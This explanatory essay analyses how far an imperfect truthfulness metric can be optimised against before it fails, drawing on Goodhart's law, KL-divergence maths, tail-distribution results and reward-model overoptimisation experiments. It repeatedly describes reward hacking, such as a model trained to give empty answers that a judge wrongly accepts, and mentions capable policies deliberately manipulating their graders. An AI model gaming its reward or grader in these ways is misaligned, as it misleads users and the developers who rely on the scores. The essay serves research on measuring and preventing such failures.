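# How much optimisation pressure an imperfect truthfulness metric can absorb

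## What a truthfulness metric is and how optimisation pressure is measured

A truthfulness metric is any procedure that gives a language model's answer a score meant to reflect how true the answer is. Developers use such metrics to compare finished models. They also optimise against them, either by training a model to score higher or by drawing several answers to the same question and keeping the one with the best score. Every metric scores some answers wrongly, and these errors do more harm when developers optimise against the metric. If a grader passes one false answer in fifty, a model's average score barely changes, but training with that grader rewards the model for producing that kind of false answer more often.

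An experiment with mathematics problems shows this happening on a small scale. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. The only reward came from a judge, a second language model that decided whether each answer agreed with a reference solution. The judges were good by ordinary standards. The six that the experimenters measured on the model's own answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) of 0.93 to 0.99. Yet one judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of 471 test problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%.

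The small model almost never gave any of the fourteen kinds of empty answer under study on its own (19 of 174,760 answers), so the experimenters planted all fourteen through a short round of preliminary training. Reinforcement learning then increased the share of answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge in 12 of the 21 runs that started from a planted model and used hard problems. It did not increase that share in any of the runs on easy problems or in any of the three control runs without planting.

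That result partly supports each side of an old disagreement. One side holds that any fixed measure fails under enough optimisation, because training will eventually find whatever the grader wrongly accepts, and that a better grader only delays this. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human preferences, calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in such training. The other side holds that a reasonable measure stays reliable as long as the optimisation is weak enough, with answers getting truer and the grader's errors remaining too rare to matter. The three control runs seem to support the second view, but they lasted only 300 training steps, and nobody knows what would have happened by 3,000.

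### Truthfulness and honesty

A score could reflect truthfulness or honesty, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two. A truthful system states only what is true, while an honest system states only what it believes. A model that has picked up from the web that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and repeats this, may be honest (if it has beliefs at all), but it is not truthful. Honesty guarantees truthfulness only in a system whose beliefs are all true.

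Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI, for two reasons. First, a checker can compare a statement with the world without settling what it means for a language model to believe something. Second, optimisation pressure on a measure of honesty can corrupt a system's beliefs instead of correcting its statements. If training rewards honesty but also accidentally rewards a particular false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

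Evans and colleagues point out that, under their definition, a system that never states anything is perfectly truthful. A model that refused every question would therefore get the top score on a metric that only counted falsehoods, so usable metrics also have to give credit for informative answers. Because nobody knows everything that is true, Evans and colleagues propose the more modest target of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. A working metric is likewise limited to what its checker can establish, which overlaps with the truth more in some subjects than in others.

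### The kinds of metric

The simplest metric compares the model's answer with a reference answer written beforehand. This suits questions with short, settled answers, and a fixed rule can often make the comparison. When these rules make mistakes, they tend to reject correct answers. Lyu and colleagues used a rule that looked for the final answer in a marked box, and it agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses. In all five disagreements, the model had given the right answer but left out the box.

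For longer answers, a claim checker splits the text into single claims, searches for evidence on each, and reports the share that the evidence supports. This share is close to the share of true claims only when the sources are good. The checker passes false claims that a bad source supports and fails true claims that no source mentions.

A person or a judge model can also read the answer and grade it. This works for nearly any question, but the grade reflects what looks true to the grader. Evans and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI systems come to know more than the people who check them. They compare the future human grader to a hunter-gatherer who has to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

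Lie detectors for language models are usually small classifiers that take the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and estimate whether the model represents its statement as false. If they work, they measure honesty, so they don't flag sincere mistakes.

Finally, a model can state the probability that its answer is right, and the score can depend on both that probability and whether the answer was right. Under a formula called a proper scoring rule, the model gets its best average score by stating the true probability. The score still relies on another metric to determine which answers were right, so any errors in that metric carry over into the score.

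### Policy, proxy and gold measure

Most of the vocabulary for optimising against a metric comes from reinforcement learning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and researchers call the model, seen in this way, a policy. The starting policy is the model before optimisation against the metric. A reward is a number attached to an answer. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, looks up their rewards, adjusts the model's parameters to make the well-rewarded answers more probable, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. Best-of-n takes less compute and leaves the parameters unchanged. It draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

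The reward often comes from a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If the people who supplied the comparisons cared about accuracy, the reward model works as a rough truthfulness metric, but it also reflects whatever else influenced their choices.

The proxy is the score that training or selection pushes up. The gold measure is a more trusted measure that plays no part in the optimisation and serves only to check the proxy. In the mathematics experiment, the judge was the proxy and the rule that looked for a boxed answer was the gold measure. Careful human grading would usually be a better gold measure, but it costs too much for experiments that need many thousands of grades. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human graders. They trained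 smaller reward models on its scores and used these as proxies. As they optimised for the proxies' scores, the large model's score first rose and then fell. They use the term overoptimisation for the stage where the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold measure falls.

Overoptimisation is different from overfitting, though people sometimes confuse the two. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model, as Lambert explains, does get better at what the proxy measures, on new questions as well as old, but the proxy is not quite the right measure. The gold measure is more trusted than the proxy, but it can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues say that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. If the proxy and the gold measure accept the same false answers, training can make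 those answers common and no curve will show it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The first of the two claims is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. He argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, some much more dangerous than others.

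Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. If the score equals the truth plus random noise, the top-scoring answer of a hundred probably owes part of its score to luck. For example, if a judge's marks for the same answer vary slightly from day to day, the answer with the highest mark will probably be less accurate than its mark suggests, but it is still the best choice. When truth and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the expected share of the top answer's lead over the average that is real is half. Every inexact metric has this effect, but by itself it never makes harder selection harmful.

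In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into territory where the old relation between score and truth no longer holds. Suppose that ordinary answers with more dates and figures are more often correct, and a reward model has learned this. Strong enough optimisation against that model produces an answer crammed with invented dates. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the effect with a cloud of points in which proxy and goal are correlated, cut off at a large circle. If we draw a few points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, the goal improves too. If we draw enormously many, the winner sits at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average. The lone opening brace is also an example of extremal Goodhart, since a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how it will score strings that those answers almost never contain.

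Causal Goodhart arises when a score correlates with truth only because a third factor causes both. For example, careful writers tend to check their facts and cite sources, so answers with citations tend to be right. A model trained to add citations will add them without checking its facts. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that this mechanism disappears when one only selects existing cases with a high proxy value, without intervening to raise it. Best-of-n selects among answers the starting policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes how answers are produced, so there is reason to expect reinforcement learning to suffer more from causal Goodhart.

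Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, a manufacturer that learns which websites a claim checker consults can plant a false claim about its product there. The policy itself could also be that party, if it is capable enough to manipulate the metric deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for stronger models.

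The first claim can be stated mathematically. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Over the set of all policies that choose with probabilities, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value, so an imperfect truthfulness metric is hackable.

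The theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies exists where moving from one to the other raises the score and lowers truthfulness. It does not show whether training from a given start ever makes that move, or makes it early. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and asks for one that separates reasonable proxies from rewards that had nothing to do with the goal. The result is also different when there are few options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected form of the second theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which says that any finite set of policies that meets a mild condition has a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. A developer who picks among twenty finished models faces a finite set of this sort, though the theorem does not guarantee that the developer's metric is one of these proxies.

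*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of both claims. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it brings about catastrophe. But for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the present level. This second result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", shows only that such a proxy exists, not that any decent proxy would work, and neither result gives a numerical limit for a particular metric. As theorems, the two claims are compatible. The remaining dispute is over how much optimisation pressure a metric can absorb, and settling it requires a unit for measuring that pressure.

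### KL divergence and the best-of-n formula

One could count training steps, or the n in best-of-n. The usual measure that applies to both is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the optimised policy π from the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], with the answers y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is calculated by drawing many answers from the optimised policy, taking the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each has become, and averaging the results, which gives a figure in nats. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. If the starting policy says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the optimised one always says "yes", the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It would be the same if the optimised policy always said "no", whichever answer is true, because KL measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction.

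For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy can be calculated by ranking answers by their proxy score. The rank u runs from 0 to 1 and is scaled so that a single draw from the starting policy has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u]. For the best of n draws, E[ln u] is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. Best-of-16 therefore comes to 1.84 nats whether the metric is a superb fact-checker or a rule that keeps whichever answer comes first in alphabetical order.

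The derivation assumes that no two answers tie and that each answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that outside these conditions the formula gives an upper bound, which can be very loose. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers. However large n is, the policy can at most always pick the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2.

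| n | Formula (nats) | True KL with two equally likely answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

This matters for truthfulness because factual questions often have short answers. If the starting policy answers "Paris" half the time, the formula badly overstates how far best-of-1,000 moves that policy. The formula is close for moderate n when the output is a page of prose, because any exact wording is very unlikely.

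Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms optimise. Reinforcement learning can increase KL through changes of wording that affect neither the proxy nor the gold measure, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add very few nats. In their experiments, KL grew roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning without a penalty.

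The opening case shows how wide the gap can be. The small model wrote empty answers of the fourteen kinds about 0.011% of the time. Best-of-16 can return one only if it appears among the 16 draws, so their share can rise to 0.17% at most, even if the judge always prefers them. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. If the initial rate is the same on every problem, a policy that raised these answers to 26% of its output and kept its other answers in the same proportions would have a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats from the initial model, the same as best-of-16.

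That is a worst case. Gao and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments. At equal KL, reinforcement learning had overoptimised less than best-of-n, and had also gained less. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL. The proxy score also has a drawback as a unit, because a point on one metric has no fixed equivalent on another.

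## Why selecting for a high score can stop selecting for truth

In the simplest model of an imperfect metric, an answer's score is U = V + X, where V is how true the answer is and X is the metric's error on it. Selection keeps the answers that score above some threshold. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) finds that how raising the threshold affects the average V of the kept answers depends mostly on how rare very large errors are. If they are rare enough, developers can select as hard as they like, but otherwise strong selection ends up with answers that are, on average, no truer than the ones it started from.

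### Normally distributed error

Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. The average truth of answers with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = b·u, where b = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

and σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of truth and error. To derive this, subtract bU from V. The covariance of V with U is σ_V² and the variance of U is σ_V² + σ_X², so the remainder V − bU has zero covariance with U. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, and the average of V is b·u.

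If truth and error vary equally, b is one half, as given earlier for regressional Goodhart, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected truth of 2. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) gives the same figures for trials that measure an intervention's quality with some noise.

With both variances equal to 1, each extra point of score adds half a point of truth on average, however high the score already is. The highest score among n answers grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). The best of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5 and an average truth of 1.2, compared with 4.6 and 2.3 for the best of 1,000, and 5.4 and 2.7 for the best of 10,000. Harder selection therefore makes the score overstate the truth by more, but average truth keeps rising.

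Even here the gain is limited. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a model in which the true quality of each possible response is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the metric learns about quality only from M comparisons between pairs of responses. The paper proves that a policy within K nats of the starting policy can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The gain also cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given question, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and provide no information about the rest. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of pressure.

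### Heavy-tailed error

Thomas and Kwa warn against assuming normal distributions by default, because their tails thin out much faster than those of most real quantities. The shape of the tails determines whether a high score is more likely to come from moderate amounts of truth and error together or from an extreme amount of one of them. If truth V and error X are standard normal, an even split is the more probable way to reach a score of t, with a density proportional to e^(−t²/4), against e^(−t²/2) when one of the two supplies the whole score. If the densities fall off like e^(−√x) instead, the even split has a density proportional to e^(−1.41√t) and the one-sided case has e^(−√t), which is about sixty times as large at t = 100. Very high scores then consist almost entirely of truth or almost entirely of error, and if the error has the heavier tail, they consist of error.

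The table below compares two metrics when V is standard normal. One has a standard normal error, and the other has a heavy-tailed error that is never negative and exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. Keeping the top-scoring share q of answers gives a KL divergence of ln(1/q).

| Share of answers kept | Pressure (nats) | Average truth, normal error | Average truth, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
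| 30% | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 2.8% | 3.6 | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| 0.56% | 5.2 | 2.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.08% | 7.1 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.01% | 9.1 | 2.78 | 0.14 |

With the heavy-tailed error, average truth peaks when the developer keeps roughly the top tenth of answers. Under stricter selection, it falls back towards zero, the average without any selection. Yet this metric is better by the usual standard. Because its error has a variance of 0.75 instead of 1, its score has a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, against 0.71 for the other metric. A developer who chose between the two by correlation would pick the one that fails under strong selection.

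Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both patterns in general form, assuming that truth (V) and error (X) are independent. Average truth returns to its unselected value if V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and V's tail is thinner than X's by more than a linear factor. Subexponential means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them alone almost certainly accounts for it. Average truth instead rises without limit if V has no upper bound and X's tail thins faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. The paper also shows that KL penalties fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

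A truthfulness metric fits these conditions only loosely. The share of true claims in an answer cannot exceed 1, and most graders have a maximum score. An error with a maximum cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues count an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. In both results, optimisation also means keeping only answers that score above a threshold. This describes best-of-n fairly well but leaves out tendencies specific to reinforcement learning.

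*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" to mean an outcome as bad as no selection at all, and nothing worse can happen under its assumptions. If the error is independent of the truth, a truer answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a less true one, so selection cannot push average truth below its starting value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form occurs. Selection can leave answers less true than they were at the start only if the error also depends on the truth.

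### Errors that depend on the truth

This dependence is probably typical. Thomas and Kwa expect it when people rate research plans, since more complicated plans vary more in value and are harder to assess. Obscure claims pose a similar problem for a judge of factual answers, because language models often get them wrong and the judge cannot check them well.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to find an error that averages zero at every level of truth but still makes the selected answers worse than random ones. In one solution, truth V is again standard normal, and the metric is exact except on fairly false answers, those with V between −2 and −1, where its error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. If the developer keeps the top 17% of answers by score, their average truth is 1.26. The top 0.3% average 0.54, and the top 0.06% average −0.96, well below the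 starting average of zero. At very high scores, fairly false answers with large positive errors outnumber extremely true answers, so strong selection mostly picks false ones. This happens even though the metric is unbiased and all the tails are light.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the trouble in practice comes from dependence. They examined two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's rewards for random strings were harder to classify. They then searched for strings that Starling would reward highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average reward, and the chat model gave it a log-probability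 of about −1,340.

If these errors were also independent of quality, the theorem would rule out overoptimisation. But Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimisation with their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that high-error answers also tend to be bad ones, but they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open models too. Two reward models are not much evidence, but the result suggests that a developer cannot rely on light tails alone. Kwa and colleagues also report that the theorem becomes false when the independence assumption is relaxed in the obvious ways.

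### A false answer with the top score

The same metric can be reliable at one optimisation pressure and useless at another. Suppose one kind of false answer gets the highest possible score, perhaps because it cites an authoritative-looking source that does not exist, and the starting policy produces it once in 10,000 draws. Best-of-n returns this answer whenever it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

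Suppose also that the starting policy gives a true answer 20% of the time, and that the metric scores every true answer above every false one except those of the special kind. Best-of-n then returns a true answer if the draws include at least one true answer and no false answer of the special kind.

| n | KL by the best-of-n formula (nats) | Returns the false top scorer | Returns a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
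| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 59% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 97% |
| 35 | 2.58 | 0.35% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at about n = 35, where selecting for a high score has turned a policy that is usually wrong into one that is almost always right. By n = 10,000, the selected answer is usually the same falsehood, even though the average score is higher than at any smaller n.

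Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A developer who graded 1,000 answers from the starting policy by hand would have a 90% chance of never seeing the false top scorer. They could learn something from that test about best-of-16, which draws far fewer answers than they checked, but very little about best-of-10,000. Improving the metric also helps only modestly when pressure is measured in nats. If the developer makes the false answer ten times rarer, best-of-n needs ten times as many draws to reach the same 63% chance of selecting it, which adds only 2.3 nats to the pressure the metric can absorb.

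### What the unhackability theorem implies

A pessimist might answer that the example has a safe range only because it assumes a single flaw, and that the theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes every imperfect metric hackable over the set of all policies. In symbols, the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average reward that a policy earns.

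Requiring that no policy score higher than a more truthful one is a very demanding standard. A metric can fail it even if it never ranks a falsehood above a truth. Suppose a question has three possible answers. A well-explained true answer scores 1, a terse true answer scores 0.6 and a polished false answer scores 0.5. A policy that always gives the terse answer averages 0.6 and is always right. A policy that gives the well-explained answer 60% of the time and the false one 40% of the time averages 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time. The metric is hackable because moving from the first policy to the second raises the score and makes the answers true less often.

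No sensible search would make that move. If the starting policy gives the three answers equally often, best-of-n is right with probability 1 − (1/3)ⁿ, which rises with every draw. Maximising the score completely leads to the well-explained true answer. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They mention experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising nine hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five cases. They also suggest weaker definitions for future work, such as one that weights each misranked pair by the chance that optimisation will encounter it.

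The exceptions depend on which policies are available. In the three-answer example, if a policy must always give the same answer, only three policies remain and the metric no longer misranks any pair of them. More generally, a finite set of policies has some useful unhackable proxy as long as the policies do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds. If a developer can only turn a single dial between two behaviours, any proxy that is not constant ranks the settings either correctly or exactly backwards, assuming truthfulness varies along the dial.

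Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds under less drastic restrictions, such as considering only policies close to the best achievable score or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region in which policies can vary in every direction. If the starting policy gives every answer some probability, the policies within a given KL divergence of it also form such a set, however small the limit. So a pressure budget of a hundredth of a nat would not make an imperfect truthfulness metric unhackable, even if no search within that budget did any harm. A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to tell whether a given budget is safe.

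### More capable policies

A better argument for pessimism is that the metric alone does not determine how much pressure is safe. In the example where the top-scoring answer is false, the safe amount depends on how often the starting policy produces that answer. A more capable model might well produce such answers more often, because it writes more convincing falsehoods or better predicts what graders reward.

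Suppose the developer keeps the metric but replaces the starting policy with one that gives a true answer 60% of the time instead of 20%, and produces the false top scorer once in 100 draws instead of once in 10,000. The share of true answers from best-of-35 falls from 99.6% to 70%. Accuracy now peaks at n = 5, where it is 94%. Although the new policy is three times as accurate on a single draw, the old limit on optimisation pressure is no longer safe.

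The experiment by Lyu and colleagues offers some support, since accepted wrong answers became more common only in runs where the researchers had first planted empty answers in the model. This confirms that the starting frequency matters, but planting answers differs from making a model more capable. Greater capability could also help, since a model that is right more often needs less selection.

The selection model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* takes the pessimistic argument to its limit. An agent knows exactly which outcomes each of its possible policies would produce, and it picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. The designer has to fix the proxy without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be attainable. To keep the agent's average true reward above a safety threshold V†, the proxy must contain at least

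(1/p) · KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

bits of information about the true reward. Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q, and the KL divergence is in bits. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's goal. The p in this formula is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over environments and taken for whichever outcome has the highest chance. When p is small, the proxy has to identify a good outcome for each of the many situations the agent might face, and a mistake at the top of any one list is enough for the agent to choose a bad outcome.

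In this model, a threshold counts as catastrophic if it lies between what the agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated reward and what the designer would have without any informed agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) develops this into a separate definition. Its two reference values are the value attained if no agent is deployed and the typically far lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. This is a stronger sense of "catastrophic" than Thomas and Kwa's. For a question-answering system, it would mean that users end up knowing less than if they had never had the system.

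The size of the bound depends on the values chosen for its terms. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

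The bound also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one tells you nothing about the others. This assumption fails for truthfulness, because a judge that knows the capital of France can grade the answer in any wording. The paper extends the bound to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argues that it stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That condition is plausible for the long-running software agent the paper considers, but much less so for short factual answers, where a capable model can nearly always produce some wording of the truth. Because the main result assumes the agent knows its environment completely from the start, it gives no estimate of how much the safe amount of pressure shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

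## Measured curves of proxy score against true quality

To find where a gain turns into a loss, researchers optimise against a proxy to different degrees and check each result with a more trusted measure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used human judgement as that measure. The researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers preferred the models' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as the reward rose.

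The same researchers used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a cruder metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with any of their reward models, and at a much lower level, so the turning point depends on the proxy as well as the task. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from models trained without reinforcement learning. When they came from a model trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than guessing.

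### A gold reward model in place of people

To fit a formula to such a curve, Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, while the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, explains that the difference in size imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model of finite size to capture.

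The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

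With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the answers away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

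Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial rather than deriving them from a theory. The best-of-n formula has better support. They settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

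### Where the curves turn

The turning point is where the slope of R reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at

d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak lies at

ln d = a/b − 1, where the gain is b·d.

Suppose best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.25. These values are invented, but they give a curve of a plausible size.

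| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at 4 nats and loses its whole gain by 16 nats. Other constants change these values, but under the best-of-n formula the gain always disappears at four times the KL of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it disappears at about 7.4 times (e squared) the KL of the peak.

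Both curves are quite flat around the peak, which should help anyone who has to set a pressure budget without knowing the exact turning point. Best-of-n gets 75% of the largest possible gain at a quarter of the ideal KL, 91% at half the ideal KL, and 83% at twice the ideal KL.

But the turning point for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the constants, because it depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from 7.4 to 20 nats, while the best-of-n turning point rises by only 56%. A small error in fitting b to early data can therefore put the predicted peak of a reinforcement learning run far from the real one.

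The formulas also don't show whether weak optimisation is safe. As long as a is positive, best-of-n improves the gold score at first, whatever the value of b. In these experiments a was positive, but it may not be for other proxies. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the theory in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement. An immediate decline is easy to imagine for truthfulness. If a judge scores a popular misconception above the truth, the false answer wins whenever both are drawn, so even best-of-2 makes the policy less accurate on that question. Average accuracy over thousands of questions can rise while accuracy on a few falls from the start.

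### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies withstood more pressure. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of a for every proxy, and only b fell as the proxies grew, which made the peak later and higher.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much better one.

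Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score, and their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. This is some evidence against the worry that a more capable policy can safely be optimised less. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model could manipulate its grader on purpose.

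Developers would benefit most from a test that predicts a proxy's robustness before they optimise against it. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Later results count against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that compared short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size on the same fixed set of stories, but the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings.

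The clearest case involved judges and policies with 4 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies in Elo points computed from the gold judge's head-to-head comparisons. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 points and the one trained with the reasoning judge at 803. By step 460, the second policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training. The comparison is not a clean test of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and a small follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. But a developer who had chosen the reasoning judge for its accuracy would have got the worse policy. In these experiments, a judge's size was a better guide to how good the policy would be, and among verdict-only judges, increasing the size kept helping even when the judge was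 larger than the policy.

Developers can also push the turning point back by training a new proxy on the policy's latest answers. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, and that a and b stay the same throughout. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

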